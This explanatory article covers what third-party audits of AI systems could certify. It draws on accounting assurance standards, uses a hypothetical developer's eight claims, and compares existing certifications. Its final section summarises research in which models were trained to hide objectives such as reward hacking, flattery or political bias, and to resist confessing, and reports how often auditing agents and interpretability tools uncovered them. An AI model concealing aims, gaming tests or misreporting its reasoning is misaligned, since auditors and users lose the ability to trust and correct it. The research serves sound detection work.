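# What a third-party audit of AI systems could certify, and why auditors disagree about what is technically possible

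## What is a third-party audit, and what does it mean to certify something?

An audit is a structured examination of a claim against a written standard. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the organisation making the claim examines it and signs a conclusion for other people to rely on. The best-known example is the audit of company accounts. In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and six such companies in the US agreed under a White House accord to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Most of the vocabulary for these new audits comes from accountancy and from product testing and certification.

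### The five parts of an audit

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop wants a bank loan. The shop's accounts value its warehouse stock at $200,000 on 31 December. The bank cannot easily check that figure and has some reason to doubt it, since the owner wants the money. So the owner hires an auditor.

The owner's figure is the claim. The criterion is the accounting rule that a business records stock at what it cost or what it would now sell for, whichever is lower. For evidence, the auditor counts a sample of the sofas, matches them to supplier invoices and looks at recent sale prices. Suppose a leaking roof has ruined a few sofas, so the true figure is $1,500 lower than the owner's. The auditor must judge whether an error of that size is "material", which means it could change a lender's decision. This one is not, so the auditor signs a report for the bank stating that the figure is fair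 in all material respects.

The rest of the audit depends on the criterion. Without it, "worth $200,000" could mean the purchase price, the retail price or the price at a closing-down sale, and two honest auditors could reach figures that differ by half.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for the accounting profession worldwide, breaks an audit down a little differently. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers examinations of anything other than historical financial information, so it is the natural standard for an AI company's safety claims. The framework published with it lists five elements: a relationship between three parties (the auditor, the party responsible for the subject and the intended users), a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. IAASB also distinguishes attestation engagements, in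 which someone else does the measuring and the auditor checks the result, as with the shop, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring too. An AI auditor could do either, by checking a developer's account of its own safety tests or by running new ones.

### First, second and third parties

The usual definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC. An examination is first-party if the organisation carrying it out provides the thing being examined or is itself being examined. It is second-party if the examiner has an interest as a user, like a retailer checking a supplier's factory. It is third-party if the examiner is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

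An audit by someone outside the company is not always a third-party audit. ISO/IEC classes an internal audit as first-party even when an external consultant performs it, if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. By that reasoning, a developer that brings in outside specialists to attack its model and directs their work has commissioned a first-party exercise.

The line between second and third parties is less clear. ISO/IEC gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, whereas ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classify statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The definitions also don't depend on who pays the auditor. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and under IAASB rules the management of the audited company may hire the auditor.

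### Tests, inspections, audits and certificates

In AI, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might ask a model 500 virology questions and count the correct answers. ISO/IEC's nearest term is "testing", which means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. A score of 60% is one such characteristic, but judging it a pass or a fail requires a criterion.

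Red-teaming is testing in which people act as attackers and look for inputs that make the system misbehave. It produces a list of weaknesses. A short list may mean that the system is robust, or that the team didn't have enough time to find more.

Inspection goes further than testing. An inspector examines a thing, such as a boiler, and determines whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far specified requirements are met. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit begins. The definitions of inspection and audit are similar, but in practice inspectors mostly look at physical things, while auditors often look at how an organisation works. An auditor may use test scores, red-team findings and inspection reports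 as evidence.

An audit can lead to certification, which ISO/IEC defines as a third party's attestation that an object fulfils specified requirements. When a company makes such a statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". An audit can also end without a certificate, for instance because the company failed. Readers can't interpret "certified safe" without knowing which requirements the certifier applied. A certificate also has a stated scope, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation is an authoritative body's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial.

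ISO/IEC uses "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Under these definitions, an auditor can verify a developer's claim that it ran certain tests before releasing a model, but can at most confirm that it is plausible that the model will not help anyone build a weapon next year.

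People who work on AI use these words more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty contributors from research institutes, testing organisations and universities, uses "verification" for confirming any specific claim, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for both. In the audit it proposes, an outside party with deep access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, uses "third-party AI assessment" for a range of proposals, from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve systems before release. Readers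 therefore have to check which activity a writer means by "audit". A laboratory that publishes a model's test scores has evaluated the model, but it has audited the model only if it also judged the results against a criterion fixed beforehand.

### How much confidence a signature conveys

Accountants use "assurance" to mean the confidence that an independent examination gives, and they offer it at two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives the opinion that the company has complied with the law in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied.

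Reasonable assurance can take much more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance on the furniture shop's stock, an auditor might question the owner and compare the figure with last year's. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also study the shop's controls, such as the rule on who may alter stock records, and do more than ask staff to confirm that these controls exist. If the auditor plans to rely on the controls, the IAASB requires evidence that they work. A limited-assurance report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given.

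Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test samples, controls can fail, and most evidence is, in the IAASB's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive". Auditors do not ordinarily express their level of assurance as a number.

The IAASB's rules largely prevent auditors from using limited assurance as a fallback for a difficult subject like AI. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and an auditor who fails to find enough evidence for a positive opinion is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

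An auditor who is satisfied issues an unmodified, or "clean", opinion. The auditor modifies the opinion if the claim is materially wrong or if the auditor could not get the evidence needed, which accountants call a scope limitation. The form of the modified opinion depends on whether the problem is confined to one part of the subject or is "pervasive", meaning that it spreads throughout the subject or affects a substantial share of it.

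| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer (no opinion) |

A qualified opinion contains the words "except for". If a flood had closed one small storeroom, the auditor could approve the shop's figure except for the goods inside it. If half the sofas turned out not to exist, the opinion would be adverse. If the owner refused to unlock the warehouse, the auditor would either disclaim, which means formally refusing to give an opinion, or resign. IAASB also requires auditors to turn down an engagement if they can see that limits in the client's proposed terms will result in a disclaimer, unless the law requires the engagement. An AI developer would be setting such limits if it asked for an opinion on its training practices but offered the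 auditor only the public chat window.

Another service looks like an audit but gives no assurance. Under IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures. The practitioner carries them out and reports only the procedures and the factual findings, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. In the shop, the practitioner might count the sofas in aisle four and report that there were 31. The client has to acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose, and the practitioner need not be independent unless another rule requires it. An assurance auditor, by contrast, chooses the procedures and may have to add more if they find something unexpected.

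Agreed-upon procedures suit much AI testing fairly well. "We ran these 500 questions on this version of the model on 3 March, and it answered 312 correctly" is a finding that another tester could check. Reporting it does not imply that a score of 312 is safe. Others may misrepresent the finding, however, and the IAASB tells practitioners to avoid inappropriate use of the words "audit", "assurance" and "review" in reports that give no assurance.

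Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels, which run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. These levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust, whereas the accountants' two levels differ in how much work the auditor does and how the conclusion is worded. At the lower AI levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor should be able to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

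Few accountants could judge an AI model on their own, and few AI researchers are trained in assurance, so an auditor will often need outside specialists. IAASB allows this but holds the auditor who signs solely responsible for the conclusion. The revised rules on using external experts in IAASB (2026) apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### What "the AI" can refer to

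An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them step by step using huge quantities of text and other data. Experts cannot read the weights to learn what the program will do, as they can with ordinary code. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable computers can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards.

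A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. People use it through a system that adds standing instructions from the developer, filters that block some requests, tools such as web search, and software that manages accounts and stores conversations. When a hospital or a bank connects that system to its own records and working routines, the result is called a deployment. The company behind the model trains it, guards its weights and decides when to release it.

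An audit can examine any of these, and the results can differ. Suppose the claim is that "the AI" does not give instructions for making a nerve agent. The bare model may give them when asked, even if the product has a filter that blocks the request. A business customer's deployment may use a weaker filter, and if the company guards the model's weights badly, a thief can run the model with no filter. An auditor could therefore truthfully report a good result for the product and still mislead readers about the danger.

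Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the risk of the whole from one part examined in isolation. They want auditors to look at the entire organisation, partly because a model can do harm inside the company that built it before any customer has seen it. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) add earlier stages to the list of what could be audited, including the choice of data and the procedures for developing and testing a model. They also give a practical reason for auditing the organisation against a management standard such as ISO 42001: AI systems differ so much between industries that a single technical or performance standard may be unworkable. However, a hospital cannot infer how a particular model will behave from evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way.

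### Criteria and records

Accountants agreed long ago on how to value a sofa, and the furniture shop's auditor can count the sofas and check the invoices and bank balances. AI auditors often lack both an agreed way to measure what they are auditing and the evidence to check it against.

The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is the difficult requirement for AI, because different auditors who apply the same criterion in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, and "the model is acceptably safe" is too vague until somebody states which harms count, how to measure them and how much harm is too much. Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and find no agreed answer.

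The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran into the same gap when it asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) suggests that an audit should ask, among other things, whether a system has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree". One commenter had told the agency that auditors who might be liable for false assurance should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. NTIA's question is hard to answer with a yes or no until someone defines "sufficient". NTIA accepts that without consensus standards, auditors may end up weighing many factors. In that case, it considers it critical that they disclose the audit's scope and method, so that readers can compare audits.

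Claims about a language model are harder to check against records than a claim about how many sofas a warehouse held on a past date. Nobody can list every request people will make of the model, and the claims that matter most to the public are about what it will do later. The IAASB notes that auditors should expect less objective evidence when the subject matter concerns the future. Some parts of an AI company do leave ordinary records, such as who approved a release and when, or which staff can access the weights.

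When only part of a subject is fit for audit, the IAASB allows an auditor to examine the part that has suitable criteria, though the auditor may need to state in the report that the conclusion does not cover the rest. For example, an auditor could sign an opinion that a developer ran every test its own policy required, but would have to tell readers that the opinion does not cover whether the model is safe.

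## Which claims about an AI system could an auditor sign?

An auditor needs a criterion and enough evidence before signing any claim. Both are easy to find for some claims that AI developers make, but neither is for others.

Imagine a frontier developer called Fernhill. It has trained a model, Fernhill 3, and built a customer-service agent on it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. Online shops connect this one to their payment systems so that it can answer complaints and issue refunds. Fernhill makes eight claims, listed here from the easiest to audit to the hardest:

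1. We ran the biological-weapons test in our safety framework before we released Fernhill 3.
2. We have a well-designed rule that stops any employee from copying the model's weights alone.
3. That rule worked throughout the first half of the year.
4. The agent turned down 291 of 300 improper refund requests in a test.
5. In real use, the agent pays fewer than one improper refund per 10,000 conversations.
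6. Fernhill 3 cannot help a novice make a biological weapon.
7. Fernhill 3 has no hidden aims.
8. Fernhill 3 is safe.

### Records and controls

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. For the claim about the biological-weapons test, the criterion is the passage in Fernhill's framework that names the test and requires it before release. The auditor needs the test log, the release record and a way to match both to the same version of the model. Records that the auditor takes directly from Fernhill's systems are better evidence than copies that staff select and send, because someone could have edited the copies. The auditor's opinion might read: "Fernhill ran the test named in section 3 of its framework on version 3.0 on 28 April, six days before it released that version." A reader still wouldn't know whether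 the model passed or whether the test was any good.

The rule about copying weights is a control, a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. To judge its design, the auditor needs an objective, here that no employee acting alone can take the weights out of the company. The auditor would read the rule, inspect the server settings and follow one copying request from start to finish. A control can be badly designed even if everyone obeys it. If Fernhill keeps backups of the weights on a server that the rule doesn't cover, an employee could copy them from there. If the auditor finds no such gap, the auditor could sign this opinion: "On 30 June, the rule was in place and suitably designed to prevent an employee acting alone from copying the weights."

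To say that the rule worked for six months, the auditor needs evidence from all six. Suppose staff copied the weights 240 times in that period for ordinary reasons, such as moving them to new servers. The auditor might pick 40 of those copies at random and check that two colleagues approved each one beforehand. They should also compare the list of requests with the servers' own traffic records, since a thief would not have filed a request. If one approval is dated an hour after the copy, the auditor has to find out why and decide whether it was a one-off. If it was, the auditor would write in the opinion that the rule "operated effectively from 1 January to 30 June" and describe the late approval in the report.

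Accountants have examined controls over computer systems in this way for decades. The work requires some knowledge of how AI companies store and move weights, but not an understanding of what the weights do.

### Scores and failure rates

A test score needs a written protocol as its criterion. The protocol should fix the version of the agent, the 300 requests, the settings, the number of attempts per request and the scoring rules. The auditor can then rerun the test, or watch Fernhill run it, and rescore a sample of the answers. The auditor should also ask for the results of every run, because a company that took the test ten times might report only its best score. The auditor can honestly sign only a narrow claim, such as "On 12 May, version 3.1 of the agent turned down 291 of the 300 requests in the attached set, scored by the attached rules." New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring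 software also report calculated figures.

Such a finding can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each one to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists changes that should lead to a targeted reassessment. These include a new model version, different standing instructions, extra tools, higher transaction limits and a new group of customers.

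The agent's 97% score in the test does not show how often it fails in real use. Suppose customers make improper refund requests in one of every 500 conversations, and the agent pays 3% of them, as it did in the test. That comes to 0.6 improper refunds per 10,000 conversations, so Fernhill's claim is true. If customers make such requests in one of every 100 conversations, the figure is 3 per 10,000 and the claim is false. Real customers may also think of tricks that the test did not include.

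An auditor would get better evidence by taking a random sample of real conversations and having people check each payment against the shop's refund policy. Because the failure is so rare, the sample would have to contain tens of thousands of conversations. The auditor could then write: "From a random sample of conversations between 1 April and 30 June, we estimate that the agent paid fewer than one improper refund per 10,000 conversations in that period." The report should also give the margin of error. The opinion could not cover next year, because the agent and the tricks used on it may be different by then.

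Somebody also has to choose the figure. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY points out that people tolerate very different levels of error from an AI that books holidays and one that performs heart surgery. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination, in which the vendor works out which risks it is trying to guard against. This later helps determine the criteria. The negotiation is a practical way to start when no comprehensive framework exists, but the vendor could use it to steer the auditor towards criteria it already meets.

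### Dangerous capabilities, hidden aims and safety

No one can test the claim that a model "cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" without first defining who counts as a novice, how much help is too much, and what to compare the model against. For instance, the criterion might be that novices using the model complete no more steps of a laboratory procedure than novices using a search engine.

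Even then, a hundred failed attempts would not prove the claim, because the next tester might disprove it by getting working instructions out of the model. The evidence is strongest when a model fails at much easier tasks on which the dangerous one depends. A model that can't answer basic biology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through advanced laboratory work. But models pass more of these easier tasks as they improve, so this evidence is unlikely to be available for a frontier model like Fernhill 3. An auditor could honestly write, "Six specialists, working for four weeks with the safeguards switched off, did not get help from Fernhill 3 above the defined threshold." The auditor should not shorten this to "cannot", because other specialists, or the same six with more time, might succeed.

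A hidden aim would be a goal that a model acquired in training, that its developer did not intend, and that its behaviour in tests does not reveal. Auditors have no agreed criterion for deciding when a model has an aim. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals one could also behave well. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but AIUC cautions that this text may not reflect the steps the model took and can give false assurance. It recommends relying on records of inputs, tool calls, human approvals and actions. Those records would help an auditor reconstruct a bad refund, but they would not establish the model's aims. Access to the weights would give the auditor more to search, but there is no agreed way to decide from such a search whether the model has a hidden aim.

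The auditor should therefore include a disclaimer: "We carried out the searches listed in the appendix and found no sign of a concealed aim. We give no opinion on whether one exists."

Most people care about the claim "Fernhill 3 is safe", but it is too vague to audit until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. AIUC thinks the institution that deploys a system should decide that, rather than the assessor or the company that supplied the system. This makes sense for refunds, because the shop loses the money, but much less sense for biological weapons, because most of the people at risk are not Fernhill's customers and have no say in the purchase. If a legislature or standards body wrote detailed requirements, an auditor could sign this: "Fernhill met the requirements of the standard in all material respects. This is not an opinion that Fernhill 3 is safe."

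### What existing certificates cover

To reassure its customers today, a company is more likely to buy standard certifications and reports than to commission eight separate opinions. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit and advisory firms, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. If Fernhill obtained all three, they would cover its claims as follows.

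| Fernhill's claim | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ran the named test before release | Only as a sample record | Only if the test is a control in scope | Only for tests within the scheme |
| 2. Weights rule is well designed | Partly, as part of the management system | Yes, if in scope | Only for controls on the certified agent |
| 3. Weights rule worked for six months | Partly | Yes, if in scope | Only for controls on the certified agent, and partly |
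| 4. Score on a defined test | No | No | Yes, for AIUC's tests of the certified agent |
| 5. Failure rate in real use | No | No | No |
| 6. No dangerous capability | No | No | No |
| 7. No hidden aims | No | No | No |
| 8. Safe | No | No | No |

**ISO/IEC 42001** is a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set goals, check its work and correct mistakes. Fernhill's certificate would mean that a certifier had examined how the company governs AI and found that it met the standard. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers (ISO, 2025). Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* explains that neither standard covers an individual AI system, and concludes that the two alone cannot provide the level of assurance that the EU's AI Act requires.

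Compact's article separates tests of the controls around a system from tests of its outputs. In its example, an invented lender called SmartLoan uses software to approve applicants, reject them or pass them to staff. An auditor could check who oversees the software and how SmartLoan handles its data, which are matters ISO/IEC 42001 covers. But the auditor would need to feed the software applications and compare the results to learn whether it treats similar applicants alike.

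There is little evidence that well-run companies produce well-behaved models, so it is unclear whether the certificate is even indirect evidence of a model's behaviour. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues built an assessment that covers both how people develop a system and what the system then does. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. They accept the common premise that good processes shape later behaviour but do not try to show causation, which they say would take long studies across many fields.

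**SOC 2** comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. It results in a report containing an accountant's opinion, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The accountant examines controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Fernhill's rule about copying weights would fit well in a Type 2 report if Fernhill included the relevant servers in the scope.

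An opinion on "processing integrity" is still about the controls, though the name may suggest that the accountant has checked the agent's decisions. An accountant who finds that Fernhill reviews a batch of refunds every week and corrects the errors could give a clean opinion on that control without estimating how many improper refunds the agent pays.

The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, automated decisions, prompt manipulation (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions) and data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from). The consultation closes on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt them earlier. The changes would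 direct accountants to more of the controls that matter for AI, but a SOC 2 report would still be a report on controls.

**AIUC-1** comes closest to certifying behaviour. AIUC launched it in 2025 for AI agents, with more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Joe Sigman, a manager at the audit firm Schellman, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards, helps the applicant close them, and attacks the agent with realistic scenarios to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or misuses its tools. An accredited auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The auditor's part can be fairly narrow. For example, BSI, a British standards and certification body, audits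 an applicant's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board gives an example close to Fernhill's refund claims. To check that an agent can't make unauthorised refunds, an assessor would look at which payment tools the agent may use, its transaction limits, its tool-call records and, in some cases, a requirement for human approval. An independent tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The assessment combines evidence about controls with a test result, and it covers the whole agent as a customer would use it.

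The certificate covers a particular product. KPMG (2026) received one for aIQ Capture, a tool it developed itself, after more than 900 technical tests. A buyer who wants to know how well the tool performed needs the pass marks and results, not just the number of tests.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes several limits of the AIUC-1 standard in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to submit and which tools and data it has. Some of the safety and society requirements call for judgement, and a vendor can meet them with documents alone. AIUC retests agents every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which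 creates a conflict of interest. Its founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents.

AIUC-1 also doesn't address Fernhill's claim about biological weapons. Its "society" area covers guardrails against misuse, including threats to national security, but these apply to the product, not the underlying model.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. For Fernhill, the two together would cover the weights rule and the refund test, more than either covers alone. Calling the review "comprehensive" is fair only if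 "business risk" excludes what someone with bad intentions could do with the model. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which sells this kind of work, welcomes the offering in *Schellman CEO* (2026). But she warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

### Reviews of a company's own safety framework

None of these packages uses Fernhill's safety framework as its criterion, even though frontier developers make their most important promises in such frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a company is doing what its framework says. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning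 reviews.

The reviewer could compare the company's conduct directly with the text of the framework. A more thorough method is to translate the text into a list of controls and check each one. For example, "we will protect the weights" might become a rule about approvals, a limit on who can log in and an alarm for large transfers. The reviewer could also grade how mature each company process is. Interviews would add evidence that logs don't contain. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers, but may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

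No single type of firm is an obvious choice for this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and they rate specialist AI testing companies low on compliance reviews and high on AI expertise. Their suggested "comprehensive" review therefore pairs a large accounting firm with experts in the field and uses technical evidence as well as documents. The company under review then publishes a summary of the results. Their "minimalist" review relies mainly on public documents and organisation charts, and the company tells the public only that a review took place, so an outsider could not use that announcement to confirm any of Fernhill's eight claims.

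A thorough compliance review could confirm that Fernhill ran the biological-weapons test and that the rule about copying weights existed and worked, but only if Fernhill had promised these things in its framework. If the framework also set a maximum score for release, the reviewer could check the recorded score against it.

Suppose Fernhill's framework says only that it will "consider the need for biological testing before major releases". A ten-minute meeting would satisfy that. A rival promises to run three named tests, have outside biologists check the results and hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. The rival does all of this, except that the biologists deliver their report two days after the release. An honest reviewer would give Fernhill a clean opinion and report a failure at the rival. Anyone who compared the two conclusions would rank the more careful company lower,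 and the rival would have a reason to promise less next year.

Homewood and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that vague commitments can set a low bar and turn a review into box-ticking. They cite OpenAI's first framework, which described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's, which stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic could comply with that clause without soliciting any input. They suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which state what will trigger an action, and having reviewers list every commitment that needs a clearer definition. These changes would make commitments easier to check, but not stricter. For example, "If we release a major model, we will ask it ten biology questions" is a clear if-then commitment, but it is nearly worthless.

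An adequacy review is harder because the reviewer must judge whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough for the risks. Homewood and colleagues treat this as a separate exercise. The review needs a criterion that the company did not write, and Brundage and colleagues propose judging developers against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies. Where those are missing or vague, a reviewer can at least print the company's commitments next to the opinion, so that readers can see how much it promised.

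## What evidence could an auditor examine, and what access does it take?

Fernhill holds almost all the evidence for and against its own claims. An auditor can prompt its model through the public website, but needs the company's permission to see the weights, training data, logs or board minutes.

Software testers classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. Grey-box access lies in between, and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as its training data,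 documentation and internal test results.

### Model outputs

An output is good evidence that a model can do something. If Fernhill 3 writes working instructions for a nerve agent, then it can do so, whatever the company wrote in its documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because querying the real system shows an auditor how it would behave in practice. Outputs are much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, as with Fernhill's claim about biological weapons.

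Outputs can also mislead an auditor about why a model behaved well. Suppose Fernhill 3 helps with none of 200 dangerous requests. The model may have refused them, or a separate filter may have blocked them. An auditor with only black-box access can't study the two parts separately, though the difference would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

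Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than the black-box access and limited documentation that outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models generally had at the time. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use that to search for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples, to look for dangerous abilities that don't appear in its ordinary answers. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should have deeper access when the stakes call for more scrutiny, and should always disclose what access they had.

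Practice has changed since then. Even AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, lets an auditor switch off safety filters and read the model's written reasoning. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* did not settle when auditors need stronger forms of access, which carry greater risks. Several experiments have since tested what auditors gain from this access.

### Weights, internal activity and training data

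In the best-known experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have an objective and conceal it. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing the objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way training scores its answers ("reward hacking"). This objective led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

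Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference, and a team that has learned the answer can't try again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early theory, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The key tools were a search engine for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which look for meaning in the model's internal activity.

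The interpretability tools had worked largely by helping the auditor find the training data behind the odd behaviour. When Anthropic repeated the game in 2026 without giving auditors that data, those with only the older tools found the motive less than 3% of the time.

A new tool raised the figure to between 12% and 15%. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The tool uses one copy of the model to turn an activation into a written description, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, but they can still be wrong. In one case, a description cited a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the original text. An auditor can catch this kind of error by reading the text, but can't easily check a description of the model's motives. Anthropic looks for themes that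 recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) tested a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It beat other interpretability methods at uncovering secrets that researchers had trained into models, and matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a finding that half of such a tool's free-form answers are too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that some further training can leave the tool unable to detect particular concepts. So if an auditor's tool finds nothing, the model may have no secret, or the tool may have missed it. Testing the tool first on a model with a known secret would help, though the tool might still miss a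 different secret.

To compare many auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58% by having another AI model write many text openings for the audited model to continue, which required no access to the audited model's internals.

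Tools that used the models' internals did less well. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

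These results weaken the case that deeper access always makes for a better audit, but several of the best tools still needed access that a public chat window doesn't offer. For example, one hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which the agent rarely discovered through chat. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in at least 14 of 16 runs.

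The success rates are also generous because they allow ten guesses, and an auditor can't certify a list of guesses. The rates varied widely with how the researchers had trained the models, and averaged only 22.2% across tools for the hardest group of models. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles future frontier models, and they warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

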